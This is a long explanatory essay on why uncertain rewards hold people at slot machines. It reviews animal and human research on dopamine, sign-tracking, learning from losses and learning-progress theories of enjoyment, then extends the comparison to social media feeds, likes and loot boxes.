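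Uncertainty strengthens sign-tracking, the tendency to approach a cue that predicts reward. Rats approach a lever more if food follows it half the time than if food always follows. If they responded in proportion to the food they expected, they would approach the unreliable lever less, because it predicts half as much food. In a 2014 experiment, M. J. F. Robinson and colleagues made it uncertain whether food would come, how much would come and where the lever would appear. According to Zack and colleagues, these rats progressed from looking at the lever to approaching, sniffing and finally biting it, while rats trained with predictable food did not.

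Sign-tracking is also a problem for the idea that dopamine only signals prediction errors. Heck, Quertemont and Anselme (2026), in *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty*, explain that rats that approach the lever and rats that approach the dish learn equally well that food is coming. Only the first group shows a strong burst of dopamine when the lever appears. Blocking dopamine disrupts sign-tracking but not the approach to the dish. They note that the two theories may be compatible, because prediction errors could make a cue attractive to the animals that rely on this kind of learning.

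Other experiments tested whether uncertain rewards change the response to a drug the animals have never taken. Rats poked their noses into a hole for saccharin, a sweetener. One group received it after a fixed number of pokes and the other after an unpredictable number. When the experimenters later gave them amphetamine, the rats from the unpredictable schedule moved more than the others, a standard sign of sensitization. They also made riskier choices on a gambling task. In a 2019 experiment with the same training, Mascia and colleagues found that these rats released more dopamine in the nucleus accumbens when given amphetamine and worked to obtain more of the drug.

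These results are stronger evidence of cause than any comparison between gamblers and other people, because the experimenters decided which rats got unpredictable rewards. But the rats never staked anything, so the experiments don't show that uncertainty makes an animal keep going when it is losing. They also show what happens to a typical rat, whereas most human gamblers get uncertain rewards for years without becoming compulsive.

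Losses could also contribute to sensitization. Zack and colleagues point out that repeatedly withholding an expected reward stresses animals and makes their dopamine systems react more strongly to later stress. The one-in-ten machine withholds a reward on 90% of spins. The researchers suggest that these losses could eventually change the motive for gambling from seeking a win to escaping the distress of having lost, which would help explain why people chase their losses. So far, this is mostly a hypothesis about how separate findings in animals and people might fit together.

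### Scans of gamblers' brains

Researchers can estimate dopamine release in people by injecting a radioactive tracer that competes with dopamine for the same receptors. When the brain releases more dopamine, less tracer binds. The method is too slow to show what happens on a single spin, but researchers can use it to compare dopamine release between conditions or groups.

In 2004, Zald and colleagues tested healthy volunteers who won money on one trial in four. When the wins came unpredictably, the volunteers released significantly more dopamine in the striatum than during a simple visual and motor task. When they won on exactly every fourth trial, they did not. The total winnings were the same, which suggests that uncertainty caused the difference. A later experiment with Parkinson's patients fits this explanation less well. The researchers told patients that they had a 25%, 50%, 75% or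 100% chance of receiving active medication, and found reliable dopamine release only at 75%. If dopamine release followed the variance of the reward, it should have been greatest at 50%.

Boileau and colleagues (2014) gave amphetamine to people with gambling disorder and to healthy volunteers. The gamblers released more dopamine in the striatum, and those who released the most also placed their bets fastest in a separate slot machine session. This matches the results from rats trained with unpredictable rewards and is some of the best human evidence for sensitization in gambling.

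People with gambling problems have unusually strong brain responses to gambling images and near-misses. But in a 2009 study by de Ruiter and colleagues, men with gambling problems showed weaker prefrontal responses to both gains and losses than other men did. An overly strong response to reward can't alone explain both results.

In 2011, Tremblay and colleagues gave people either a placebo or haloperidol, which blocks some dopamine receptors, before they played a real slot machine. On the placebo, healthy players tended to bet slightly more after larger wins. People with gambling disorder did not do this consistently, although one might expect wins to affect them more. Haloperidol made their betting resemble that of the healthy players.

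Robinson and Berridge think the setting explains many conflicting results in studies of drug addiction. Cocaine users show a sensitized dopamine response when researchers let them prepare the drug with their usual equipment, but not when the equipment is absent. Similarly, a gambler might respond strongly to a slot machine and weakly to an abstract task in a scanner. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because a researcher can blame any weak response on the setting. To test it fairly, researchers would state their prediction in advance, then show the same gamblers the same wins in a realistic game and an abstract one.

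### Slower learning from losses

People with gambling problems may instead be unusually slow to learn that they are losing. Caltech's *How Different Learning Modes May Explain Problem Gambling* describes a brain-scanning experiment with 20 problem gamblers and 20 recreational gamblers, none of whom had received treatment for gambling. Participants learned to win larger amounts in one part of the experiment and to lose smaller amounts in the other.

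The researchers think that everyone learns at a fast rate and a slow rate at once, and that behaviour depends on the balance between them. The two groups were similar in many ways, but the problem gamblers relied more on slow learning when trying to reduce losses, so they took longer to abandon a losing strategy. They also showed more activity in the insula and in the anterior cingulate cortex, which was associated with combining information slowly over time.

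To see how much the learning rate can matter, suppose an option has been costing 1 per choice and suddenly begins to cost 5. After five more choices, someone with a learning rate of 0.3 expects to lose 4.3 on the next one, while someone with a learning rate of 0.05 expects to lose only 1.9 and may well keep choosing the option.

But a slot machine's odds do not suddenly change like this. When the odds are fixed, slow learning helps in the long run because it averages out lucky and unlucky streaks. A slow learner would take longer to discover that the one-in-ten machine is a bad bet, but the learned value of a spin would still end up near 0.9.

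Problem gamblers' slow learning in the part of the experiment that involved losses doesn't show that they learn slowly from negative prediction errors and normally from positive ones. Losing money can also produce a positive error. Someone who expects to lose 3 and loses 1, for example, has a positive error of 2, so that part of the experiment produced errors of both signs. A bias in learning from negative errors would matter more, because it would permanently inflate the value of a spin and make a slot machine look profitable. To test for this bias, experimenters would need to measure how far people adjust after better and worse results from the same gamble.

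Other evidence suggests that problem gamblers respond differently to bad results. Zack and colleagues cite a blackjack experiment in which people with gambling disorder had delayed electrical brain responses to bad outcomes after risky decisions. The men in de Ruiter's study tended to repeat responses that had stopped working. None of these experiments shows that slow learning keeps people at a slot machine. The Caltech experiment, with only 20 people in each group, is also too small to show whether most problem gamblers learn this way or only some do. John O'Doherty, whose laboratory ran it, expects problem gamblers to differ from one another.

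### Gambling as a side effect

Some people start gambling compulsively after taking medication that acts on dopamine. Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine neurons, and doctors often treat it with *dopamine agonists*, drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors directly. Robinson and Berridge report that up to 45% of patients on modern agonists may experience strong new urges. In some, these urges become compulsive gambling, shopping, eating or sexual behaviour. Unmedicated patients are less likely than other people to have such problems, so the disease itself is an unlikely cause.

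This is more informative than a comparison between gamblers and non-gamblers because the medication comes before the new behaviour. Some patients have also developed gambling problems after taking aripiprazole, an antipsychotic that partly stimulates the same receptors.

The drugs might work by weakening what players learn from losses. Dopamine neurons normally pause when an expected reward fails to arrive, and Zack and colleagues suggest that constant stimulation of the dopamine receptors may hide these pauses. Removing just over a tenth of what a player learns from each loss, while leaving learning from wins unchanged, would be enough to make her value a spin on the one-in-ten machine at more than its price.

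Alternatively, the drugs might increase wanting without changing what patients have learned. In one study, Parkinson's patients took L-dopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, and looked at images related to compulsive behaviours. Patients with compulsive behaviours released more dopamine than those without. In another study, among patients who took too much of their medication, dopamine release was related to how much they wanted the drug but not to how much they liked it.

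If the drug distorts learning, an urge to gamble should build up as the patient plays while medicated and take time to fade after the patient stops taking the drug. If the drug amplifies wanting, it could strengthen an existing urge from the first effective dose. An experiment with healthy volunteers is closer to the second prediction, since a single dose of the agonist pramipexole led them to make riskier choices. The dose also weakened their brains' responses to unexpected wins, whereas a drug that simply made winning more exciting would be expected to strengthen those responses.

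The range of new urges also challenges theories that treat uncertainty as essential. Shopping and eating give much more predictable rewards than a slot machine, yet the same drugs can make them compulsive. Uncertain reward may be one way to make a dopamine system overreact, but these patients show that there are others. It also remains unclear why some patients develop new urges while more than half report none.

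### Cause or consequence

Most studies of people with gambling disorder are *cross-sectional*, meaning they compare groups at a single time, so they can't show whether a difference came before the gambling or resulted from it. Someone whose dopamine system already reacted strongly might find gambling unusually attractive. But the experiments with rats suggest that years of unpredictable rewards could produce the same reaction. Something else, such as stress or heavy drinking, could also contribute to both the gambling and the strong reaction.

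Slow learning from losses could likewise be either a cause or an effect of heavy gambling. It might lead someone to gamble for too long. But someone who has watched random results on slot machines for thousands of hours has good reason to adjust only slightly to each one, and may carry that habit into a laboratory task. The Caltech researchers reduced this ambiguity by comparing problem gamblers with recreational gamblers, since both groups have gambled, but the comparison removes it only if both have gambled equally often and for equally long.

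To find out which came first, researchers would have to test people before they started gambling and follow them for years, as the study of drinkers did. This requires a large sample. If 4% of gamblers develop problems, a study that follows 1,000 of them will end with about 40 cases, and fewer if people drop out. Researchers could run a faster test with Parkinson's patients, because doctors know when the medication will begin. Before the first dose, researchers could measure how patients learn from wins and losses, then see whether the results predict who later develops an urge to gamble.

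## Learning progress and the feeling of getting somewhere

The theory of wanting explains how someone can keep gambling after the enjoyment has gone, but not where the enjoyment came from. Several researchers trace good feelings in general to falling prediction error, so that people feel good while they are getting better at predicting or controlling what happens. Slot machines are a hard case for this idea, because once players know the odds, they can't get any better at predicting the next spin.

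### From falling errors to good feelings

Van de Cruys's theory that falling error feels good and rising error feels bad draws partly on work by Joffily and Coricelli (2013). They also proposed a role for this signal in learning. When errors rise, the world may have changed, so a learner should give new observations more weight.

Learning progress is the average error in an earlier period minus the average error in a later one. Suppose a new darts player misses her target by an average of 12 cm in her first week, then by 8, 5 and 4 cm in the next three. Her progress is 4, then 3, then 1 cm. If feeling simply followed progress, she would enjoy all three improvements.

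But people reduce errors constantly without feeling much. Someone walking down a street corrects her balance at every step and is not elated by it. Van de Cruys therefore adopts a refinement from the psychologists Carver and Scheier (1990), in which feeling depends on whether progress is faster or slower than expected:

feeling = actual progress − expected progress

If the darts player expected to improve by 3 cm every week, her feelings would be +1, 0 and −2. She would be unhappy in the fourth week even though she was throwing better than ever.

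Julian Kiverstein, Mark Miller and Erik Rietveld developed a similar theory. Kiverstein and Miller later helped apply it to video games in *Mastering uncertainty* (Deterding, Andersen and colleagues, 2022), which argues that players enjoy doing better than expected, rather than simply doing well. This could explain why people like extremely difficult games in which their characters die again and again. Players expect slow progress, so a small improvement is a pleasant surprise, and a victory after hours of failure is a very large one.

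Deterding and colleagues also separate motivation from enjoyment. People choose an activity because they expect to reduce errors in it, and they enjoy it when the errors fall faster than they expected.

### Why a slot machine ought to be dull

Neither version of the theory explains why a player who knows the odds of the one-in-ten machine would enjoy playing it. If she expects no further progress, she should feel neither good nor bad, and if she expects to get better with practice, she should be disappointed.

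The player's prospects look worse if her errors include failures to reach a goal. Van de Cruys and Deterding's group both work within *predictive processing*, the theory that the brain constantly predicts what it will sense and acts to reduce the errors. In this theory, a goal is a kind of prediction. If her goal is to go home 100 ahead, her error is the gap between 100 and her current net winnings. A win narrows the gap by 8, after subtracting the stake, and a loss widens it by 1. On average, the gap grows by 0.1 per spin, so playing should feel slightly unpleasant.

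Comparing progress with expectation removes this average displeasure without adding any pleasure. A player who expects the gap to grow by 0.1 does 8.1 better than expected when she wins and 0.9 worse when she loses. These differences equal her reward prediction errors, so when the error is about money, the theory of progress becomes the theory of reward prediction error. Its good and bad surprises cancel in the same way.

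People who hold these theories could still explain why slot machines are fun. Each spin might be satisfying because it settles a small uncertainty. The machine might also give false signs of improvement, or players might misjudge their progress because they judge it from too few spins.

### Settling one uncertainty at a time

A player who knows the odds has about 0.47 bits of uncertainty before each spin and none three seconds later. She can repeat this 1,200 times an hour.

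Some evidence suggests that resolving uncertainty is rewarding in itself. Van de Cruys describes an experiment by Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2011) in which monkeys worked to see cues that predicted their reward, although their choice did not affect it. He also cites a test in which people dealt with conflicting information, as when someone has to name the ink colour of the word "red" printed in green. People found the conflict unpleasant, but resolving it left them feeling more positive than answering an easy item did.

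However, every new spin restores the uncertainty that the last one removed. If rising uncertainty feels as bad as falling uncertainty feels good, the two cancel out. The player also soon learns to expect a result every three seconds, so getting one is no better than expected. By this reasoning too, a coin toss should be more fun than the slot machine.

The theory makes a stranger prediction when applied to the errors themselves instead of to the uncertainty. A player who forecasts a 10% chance of winning makes a small error when she loses and a large one when she wins, so a win should feel bad and the loss that follows it should feel very good.

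Van de Cruys answers this kind of objection by citing evidence that people often react negatively to a surprise at first, though only briefly, even when the news is good. He also argues that people hold many predictions at once. A winning lottery ticket contradicts a poor person's expectation of staying poor, but it fulfils her expectation of being able to feed her family. This is reasonable, but it means the theory can't predict how a win will feel without specifying which of the player's predictions matters most.

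### Signs of improvement that mean nothing

The neuroscientist Guillaume Sescousse thinks near-misses affect gamblers because in everyday life they normally mean "keep practicing and you will" succeed (PsyPost, *Nearly winning is more rewarding in gambling addicts*, 2016). In related research described in *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity*, Metcalfe and colleagues argue that people are likely to feel curious when they seem to be on the verge of learning something.

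Sescousse and his colleagues scanned 22 pathological gamblers and found that their striatum responded unusually strongly to near-misses. A drug that blocks dopamine did not change the response, which surprised the researchers. The scans don't show that the gamblers thought they were improving. The theory that near-misses feel like progress also doesn't easily explain why people usually dislike them, since progress should be pleasant. Players may dislike near-misses because their hopes rise when the first two symbols land and fall when the third misses, but that explanation no longer treats a near-miss as progress.

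A better test would be to show people three losses that come closer and closer to a win, or the same three losses in reverse order. A theory about falling error predicts that the first sequence feels better. If each near-miss has its effect separately, the order should matter much less.

People can enjoy progress in a video game without becoming more skilful. In *Cookie Clicker*, a player clicks on a picture of a cookie to earn cookies, then spends them on upgrades that produce more cookies automatically. Soon the game runs with little input from the player. Deterding and colleagues suggest that players enjoy this "fake progress" because production keeps accelerating, often faster than they expect.

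But the number of cookies really does rise, and each upgrade makes it rise faster. Nothing comparable happens on the one-in-ten machine, so a player who feels she is getting somewhere there must be misreading her results.

### Progress that is only chance

Misreading them is easy. Take a player who correctly forecasts a 0.1 chance of winning on every spin, and count a win as 1 and a loss as 0. Her squared error is 0.81 after a win and 0.01 after a loss, so her mean squared error is

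0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09

No forecast based on earlier spins can do better, so her true learning progress is zero.

Suppose she judges her progress by comparing her average error over the last 20 spins with her average over the 20 before. The squared error on a single spin has a standard deviation of 0.24. The standard deviation of a 20-spin average is 0.24/√20, or about 0.054, and that of the difference between two such averages is √2 times as large, or about 0.076. Chance alone therefore moves her measured progress up or down by nearly as much as her average error. In about 21% of comparisons, she will seem to have reduced her error by at least 0.08.

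Real learning is tiny by comparison. A player still estimating the odds by averaging past results would reduce her expected squared error by only about 0.002 between the 20th and 40th spins.

Longer windows make the comparison more reliable, but slowly:

| Spins in each window | Standard deviation of measured progress | Time to play both windows, at 3 seconds per spin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.076 | 2 minutes |
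| 100 | 0.034 | 10 minutes |
| 1,000 | 0.011 | 100 minutes |

Noise alone can't keep a player at the machine, because it looks like decline as often as progress. If she leaves as soon as her results get worse, she has a 39% chance of leaving at the first comparison. To stay for hours, she would have to give apparent improvements more weight than apparent setbacks.

One proposed formula for learning progress would have a similar effect. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, recommend ignoring the sign of the change in error. This is reasonable, because a rise in error can mean that the world has changed and there is something new to learn. But if the player applied this formula to raw 20-spin averages, her measured progress would average about 0.059 however long she played. A learner that sought progress by this measure would never lose interest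 in the machine unless it also corrected for noise.

This player can also appear to make progress just by losing more often. Her forecasts are most accurate when she loses, so her error falls when wins become rarer. Each one-win drop in the later window adds 0.04 to her apparent progress, so she would enjoy losing streaks if her mood followed this measure.

The learning-progress theory makes more sense if a player is trying to win, so that she counts every loss as an error and judges her progress by her rate of winning. The difference in this rate between two 20-spin windows has a standard deviation of about 9.5 percentage points, so she will often seem to be improving. But nearly every theory predicts that people feel better when they win more. To show that false progress has its own effect, researchers would need to find that players with equal winnings enjoy the game more when they believe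 they are improving.

### Do people follow their own progress?

All of this assumes that people keep track of their learning progress. Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*. Their 382 participants played an online game with four families of monsters. On each turn, a player chose a family and guessed which of two foods one of its members liked. In three families, the monsters' appearance determined the answer, by rules of increasing difficulty, while in the fourth the answers were random. After 15 practice guesses on each family, players made 250 more, divided among the families however they liked.

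The researchers told 196 of the players to learn as much as they could about all four families and to expect a test. These players spent 36.9% of their guesses on the random family. The other 186, who had no instructions to learn, spent 23.4% on it, close to the 25% expected if they had chosen families blindly.

Trying to learn therefore made people spend more time on something they could not learn. A gambler who believes there is a system to discover may be in the same position. However, players in this experiment received a fixed payment and had to complete all 250 guesses, so the results don't show that they enjoyed the random family or would have paid to continue with it.

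Ten and colleagues then modelled each player's choices using two measures from the last 15 guesses on a family. One was the proportion of correct answers, and the other was how much that proportion had changed from the earlier guesses to the later ones. A model with both measures beat the simpler models for 71% of the instructed players and 74% of the others.

Players who mainly followed progress also learned more than players who mainly chose whatever they found hardest. They spent less time on the random family, and 64% of them mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of the players who sought difficulty.

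This is good evidence that some people track their progress, but it doesn't show that most people seek it. The weight players gave to progress averaged close to zero and varied widely from player to player, so many must have tended to move away from families on which they were improving.

Their measured progress was also very noisy. The difference in accuracy between 7 random guesses and the next 8 has a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points, so even on the random family, a player would often have seen what looked like rapid learning.

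Other experiments suggest that people respond to both progress and novelty. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues found that people were more likely to stay in an environment when they were learning faster there. *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) reports similar behavior in a touchscreen game where children guessed where characters were hiding. The children preferred activities that were newer to them and on which they could make more progress.

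Novelty can keep people in a random environment after they have stopped learning. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) analysed how 57 people explored a network of 61 images. Participants moved between images by clicking one of three discs and had to find a prize five times. In one part of the network, 50 images led to one another at random, although one of the discs always led out.

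Participants knew there were prizes of 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs. Each person could in practice reach only one of them, because the chance of reaching either of the others was about one in 100 million on each attempt. The reachable prize was the smallest one for 21 people.

These 21 people kept returning to the random part of the network in later rounds, and their searches did not get shorter. They had a good reason to look for a better prize, but there was little left to learn in the random part. Some people who had already found the 4-franc prize also spent time there, although they had nothing more to gain. They had not simply lost their way, since at least three-quarters of participants correctly drew each link on the main route towards the prize when the researchers later asked them to draw the network.

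Modirshanechi and colleagues compared several explanations by simulating agents with different drives. An agent that sought rarely seen images matched people's choices better than agents that sought surprise or information. An information-seeking agent should lose interest in the random part as it runs out of things to learn, much as a progress-seeking agent should, so the result counts against the view that people explore only to make progress. However, the researchers regard their models, which have about 30 adjustable parameters, as summaries of behaviour more than as descriptions of how people think.

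This result is hard to apply to slot machines. With 50 random images, a participant could keep finding ones she had rarely seen. A slot machine shows the same few symbols every three seconds, so a novelty seeker should get bored with it. The search for a larger prize may be a better comparison, since it resembles playing for a jackpot. But participants paid nothing per click, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have continued at a loss.

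### Winning when there is nothing to learn

If good feelings depend on learning, wins should feel worse when people know they have nothing to learn. In *Task Learnability Modulates Surprise but Not Valence Processing for Reinforcement Learning*, Wurm, Walentowska and colleagues (2021) tested 30 people who repeatedly chose between two pictures and won or lost 2 cents each time. The results helped people make better choices in some rounds but had nothing to do with their choices in others, which the researchers called gambling. The researchers told participants which kind of round was coming. Each gambling round repeated the sequence of wins and losses from an earlier learning round, so luck could not explain any difference.

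Participants later rated both kinds of round from 0 to 100. For the questions about feelings, higher numbers mean happier.

| Question | Learning rounds | Gambling rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How interesting were the rounds? | 62 | 41 |
| How did you feel after a win? | 79 | 71 |
| How did you feel after a loss? | 26 | 39 |
| How much did you credit yourself for a win? | 70 | 58 |
| How much did you blame yourself for a loss? | 59 | 20 |

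Theories of learning progress predict the drop in interest. But wins felt nearly as good in the gambling rounds, and the difference of 8 points was not statistically significant. This is strong evidence against the idea that a win feels good only because the player is learning to predict the game. It is compatible with the idea that a win feels good because it brings the player closer to a goal.

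The researchers also recorded electrical activity in the participants' brains. An early response that distinguished wins from losses was about the same in both kinds of round. A later response followed the size of the prediction error in the learning rounds, but the researchers couldn't detect this relationship in the gambling rounds. The participants' brains apparently still registered whether a result was good but responded less to how surprising it was. This makes it less likely that gamblers who understand the odds are seeking prediction errors. The results might be different with larger stakes, since people are unlikely to get excited about 2 cents.

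The answers about credit and blame may be the most relevant to false progress. People gave themselves considerable credit for wins they knew were random, but little blame for losses. A gambler who did the same would see lucky runs as signs of skill and dismiss unlucky ones, and so could mistake random variation for steady improvement. But the evidence comes from ratings by 30 young people after a single experiment, and none of them had to decide whether to keep gambling.

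### Absorption and escape

Some slot-machine players become so absorbed that they lose track of time and of everything around them. Michael Dixon and his colleagues at the University of Waterloo call this *dark flow*. Ordinary *flow* is the absorption people feel when a task is just hard enough for their abilities, as in rock climbing or chess. Van de Cruys suggests that ordinary flow may come from making steady progress. A slot machine requires no skill, so dark flow would have to come from something else.

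In research by Dixon's group, players reported more dark flow when they bet on many lines than on one. People with more symptoms of depression or gambling problems also tended to report more dark flow. A false sense of progress could explain the effect of extra lines, because they produce many more payments that the machine celebrates. But frequent events would also hold a player's attention and distract her from unhappy thoughts, whether or not she felt she was improving.

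Many gamblers say they play to escape. Some of the people Schüll interviewed in Las Vegas told her they now played to stay in a "machine zone" where nothing else mattered, rather than to win. For players like these, a win is useful mainly because it pays for more time on the machine.

Error-based theories can try to account for escape. Deterding and colleagues suggest that games like *Cookie Clicker* might appeal most to people whose lives are unstable or frustrating. Such people have learned to expect little progress, so the game's reliable progress would feel especially good. One could extend this argument to gambling and say that a person who turns from her debts to a slot machine moves from large, persistent errors to small ones that soon end.

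But she has made no progress with either the debts or the machine. She is like the robot that turned from a leaf in the wind to a blank wall, and Van de Cruys rules out comparisons between activities. If he allowed them to explain escape, his theory would also predict that staring at a wall brings relief.

Researchers could test the two explanations by giving people two versions of a slot machine with the same speed, payouts and sounds, but adding a meter to one that suggests the player's skill is growing. If players mainly want to escape, both versions should absorb them about equally. If they want to feel that they are getting somewhere, the version with the meter should absorb them clearly more, especially if they believe the meter.

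### Playing on without enjoyment

Miller, Kiverstein and Rietveld extended their theory to addiction in 2020. They proposed that addictive drugs, by acting on dopamine, make users feel that they are doing better than expected when nothing in their lives has improved. The drug becomes more attractive, and other activities lose their appeal. They argued that addiction also involves a breakdown in how a person relates to her surroundings, and is not only a brain disease.

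This resembles Redish's model, in which cocaine adds a prediction error that learning can't remove, but here the drug produces a false sense of progress instead of inflating the value of taking it. Like Redish's model, the idea is harder to apply to gambling than to drugs, because a slot machine would have to create the false sense of progress through what the player sees and hears, and the evidence that it does is weak.

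Some compulsive gamblers keep playing after they stop enjoying it. This is consistent with the claim that good feeling is falling error, because the claim is about feelings and not about what people do. If a player feels no pleasure, the claim implies that her errors are not falling faster than she expected, which is what should happen on a random machine. But these gamblers do refute the simpler explanation that people keep playing because progress, real or false, makes them feel good.

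The theory then has to explain why they continue. Deterding and colleagues would say that people act on the progress they expect, even if they make less. But a player who has felt no improvement for years should have stopped expecting it. Another possibility, from Van de Cruys, is that habits are predictions about one's own behaviour. Someone who always plays on Friday evening then makes a prediction error if she stays at home, and can remove it by going out to play. This fits the restlessness people feel when they can't follow a habit. But it doesn't explain why gambling would become a stronger habit than any other weekly activity, while the incentive-salience theory offers a possible explanation.

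With so many options, the theory can describe almost any gambler. If she enjoys a win, it is because she has come closer to her goal. If she dislikes a near-miss, it is because her hopes have fallen, and if she likes it, it is because she thinks she is improving. If she feels nothing, it is because she is getting what she expected. Each description may be true, but none gives the theory much support, because it could also have accommodated the opposite result. Van de Cruys acknowledges that it is difficult to find out which predictions people are making, and that there is no direct evidence from the brain for the calculations he proposes.

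Theorists could make the account testable by stating in advance which error matters, over what period, and how much progress the player expects. For example, players could estimate their chance of winning before each spin and rate their mood after every 20 spins. The experimenter would calculate each player's prediction errors, then compare players who had won equally often. If valence is error reduction, players whose errors happened to fall should feel better than those whose errors happened to rise, even though neither group had learned anything.

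## Feeds, notifications and loot boxes

Many people compare social media to slot machines, and the comparison now appears in legal arguments. Isola (2026), in *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA*, writes that users don't know when or whether a like or an interesting post will come, and that this uncertainty makes them more likely to continue. One difference is that someone scrolling through Instagram usually has something to learn from the next post, which might be news, a recipe or a photograph of her sister's new flat, while a slot-machine player who knows the odds has nothing more to learn.

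The comparison covers several designs that work differently. (A *feed* is the stream of posts that an app selects for a user.)

| Design | What is uncertain | What the user does about it | What it costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pull-to-refresh | Whether there are new posts, and whether they are any good | Swipes down | A second or two, then the time spent reading |
| Endless scrolling | Whether the next post is worth seeing | Swipes up | A few seconds per post, with no last page |
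| Delayed notifications | Who has responded, and how | Opens the app | An interruption, and perhaps a longer visit than she intended |
| Likes | How many people will approve of a post | Posts, then checks | The effort of posting, and repeated checking |
| Loot boxes | Which item is inside | Pays | Money |
| Companion chatbots | What the chatbot will reply | Sends another message | Time, and sometimes a subscription |

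Delaying a notification can increase or reduce uncertainty. A badge that announces a message without showing it makes the user open the app to find out what it says. But if a phone holds all messages until noon and six o'clock, the user knows that none will arrive at three.

### How a feed differs from a slot machine

The one-in-ten slot machine returns 0.9 of what a player puts in, but a feed can be worth more to a user than the time she spends on it. Suppose she takes 3 seconds to skip a post, and one post in ten is worth a minute of her free time. Ten posts take 30 seconds and give her 60 seconds' worth of value, so a reward learner with accurate expectations should keep scrolling.

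Scrolling stops being worth her time if good posts get rarer, or if her time becomes more valuable because she has to get up at six. At one good post in 30, ten posts still take 30 seconds but are worth only 20 seconds to her. She won't notice the change immediately. If she starts at even odds and updates them after each post, as in the earlier example of the broken machine, she needs about 92 posts on average before she is 20 to 1 sure that the feed has got worse. Skipping that many takes less than five minutes, so being slow to notice can explain why someone scrolls for a few minutes too long, but not all evening.

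A feed also adapts to its user, whereas each spin of a slot machine is independent of the last. Isola describes how platforms use data about people to find the posts most likely to hold their attention. This adaptation helps separate two easily confused explanations of a user's attachment to a feed, error seeking and reward learning. An error seeker who cared only about whether each post was good or bad would be most attached to a feed in which half the posts were good, because she would be least able to predict the next one. A reward learner would prefer a feed in which every post was good, even though it would soon stop surprising her.

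Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, changed what people saw on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. They showed some consenting users posts in reverse chronological order instead of the usual ranking, and those users spent substantially less time on both platforms. The experiment can't show whether this was because the feed had fewer good posts or because it was more predictable. When most posts are dull, making good ones rarer also makes the feed more predictable. For example, if the rate of good posts fell from one in ten to one in twenty, the entropy would fall from 0.47 bits per post to 0.29.

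Prediction errors on a feed persist partly because the world keeps changing. A user can learn what happened to a friend today, and there will be more to learn tomorrow. A user motivated by learning progress could therefore stay on a feed for a long time without mistaking noise for progress. She might still get little from it, since learning what a stranger had for breakfast reduces her uncertainty but doesn't help her do anything. Whether this counts as an exploit depends on the purpose of the learning.

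A feed can also give people company. Jacobs's *Europe is coming after infinite scroll* quotes a Politico interview in which Peter Chapman of the Knight-Georgetown Institute distinguishes notifications about private messages from alerts urging someone to rejoin a livestream. Both interrupt the user and may hide their contents, but the private message comes from someone who wants to talk to her.

### White, Clark and Miller on the predictive mind

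In *Digital Being*, White, Clark and Miller (2024) explain social media use through *active inference*, a version of predictive processing in which an organism can reduce its errors by changing either its expectations or the world. For example, a person in a cold room can get used to the cold or fetch a blanket. Their account also uses *precision*, the confidence given to a prediction, an error signal or a course of action.

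White and colleagues share the view that feelings depend on how fast errors fall compared with expectation. They add that a good feeling raises the precision of whatever the person was doing, making her more inclined to repeat it. People also look for uncertainty they can resolve, which is why they enjoy jigsaw puzzles. A phone supplies such uncertainty all day. A badge or sound signals that someone has responded but not what they said, and opening the notification reveals the response. White and colleagues compare the swipe that refreshes Facebook's feed to pulling the arm of a slot machine. They also report that many phone users (estimates range from 65% to 89%) feel vibrations that didn't happen, and take this as a sign of how strongly people have learned to anticipate alerts.

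Feeds pose the same difficulty as slot machines, because each refresh restores the uncertainty that the last one removed. White and colleagues reply that anticipation is itself exciting, but their brain evidence for this comes from gambling research.

White and colleagues also propose a harm that doesn't involve unpredictable rewards. Social media shows people edited pictures of attractive, successful lives, which raises their expectations about their own looks and popularity until offline life falls short. One way to close the gap is to change the body, and they cite a survey in which more than half of cosmetic surgeons had seen patients who wanted procedures to look better online. Someone who can't close the gap may eventually learn to expect failure, which in this theory is how depression develops. Knowing that the pictures are unrealistic may not help much, since warning labels on altered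 images did not make viewers feel better in experiments.

White and colleagues note a case that seems to count against their account. Players of online role-playing games such as *World of Warcraft* spend long periods as elves and dragons, among other players, in a setting full of points and rewards, yet they do not ask surgeons to make them look like their characters. White and colleagues suggest two reasons: players do not present a dragon as a depiction of their offline lives, and they learn to leave the game's customs behind when they log off.

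That is plausible, but it implies that something other than points and uncertain rewards distorts people's expectations. The theory describes two harms, excessive use and unrealistic expectations, and a product could cause either without the other. The theory also has to explain why someone would keep using an app that increases her errors over months. The obvious answer is that each swipe reduces them for a moment. If so, the prediction depends entirely on the period over which one counts errors, which the theory doesn't fix in advance.

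White and colleagues say they are showing how social media could cause these harms, not assuming that it does. Their claims about expectations seem easier to test than their claims about anticipation, because researchers can ask people how many likes they expect or how they think they ought to look.

### Likes as rewards

In *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021) tested the much simpler theory that likes are rewards and people post to get them. Their key measurement was how long people waited between posts. They analysed over a million posts by 2,039 Instagram users and 2,127 members of forums about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening. They included the forums because some people on Instagram post for money or buy fake likes.

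Their model comes from a theory of how fast animals press levers. Posting again quickly takes more effort, while waiting means going without likes. In the simplest version, with τ for the wait, C for the effort of posting and R for the average rate of reward,

total cost = C/τ + Rτ, which is smallest when τ = √(C/R)

Someone whose posts start to earn more likes should therefore post more often. If her reward rate rises by 1%, the wait between her posts should shrink by 0.5%. The users in the model adjust their wait a little after each post instead of calculating the best one. Each adjustment depends on a reward prediction error that takes both costs into account. The users learn from reward, and nothing in the model makes them seek surprise.

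This model described the timing of posts better than a model without learning for about 70% of Instagram users. When a user's estimated reward rate was high, she waited about 18% less between posts, or roughly eight hours less. On the forums, the wait was 8% to 18% shorter. A 1% increase in the reward rate was associated with waits that were 0.34% shorter on Instagram and 0.18% to 0.41% shorter on the forums. These reductions are somewhat smaller than the simple formula predicts. When the researchers sorted users into four groups, one group hardly responded to likes.

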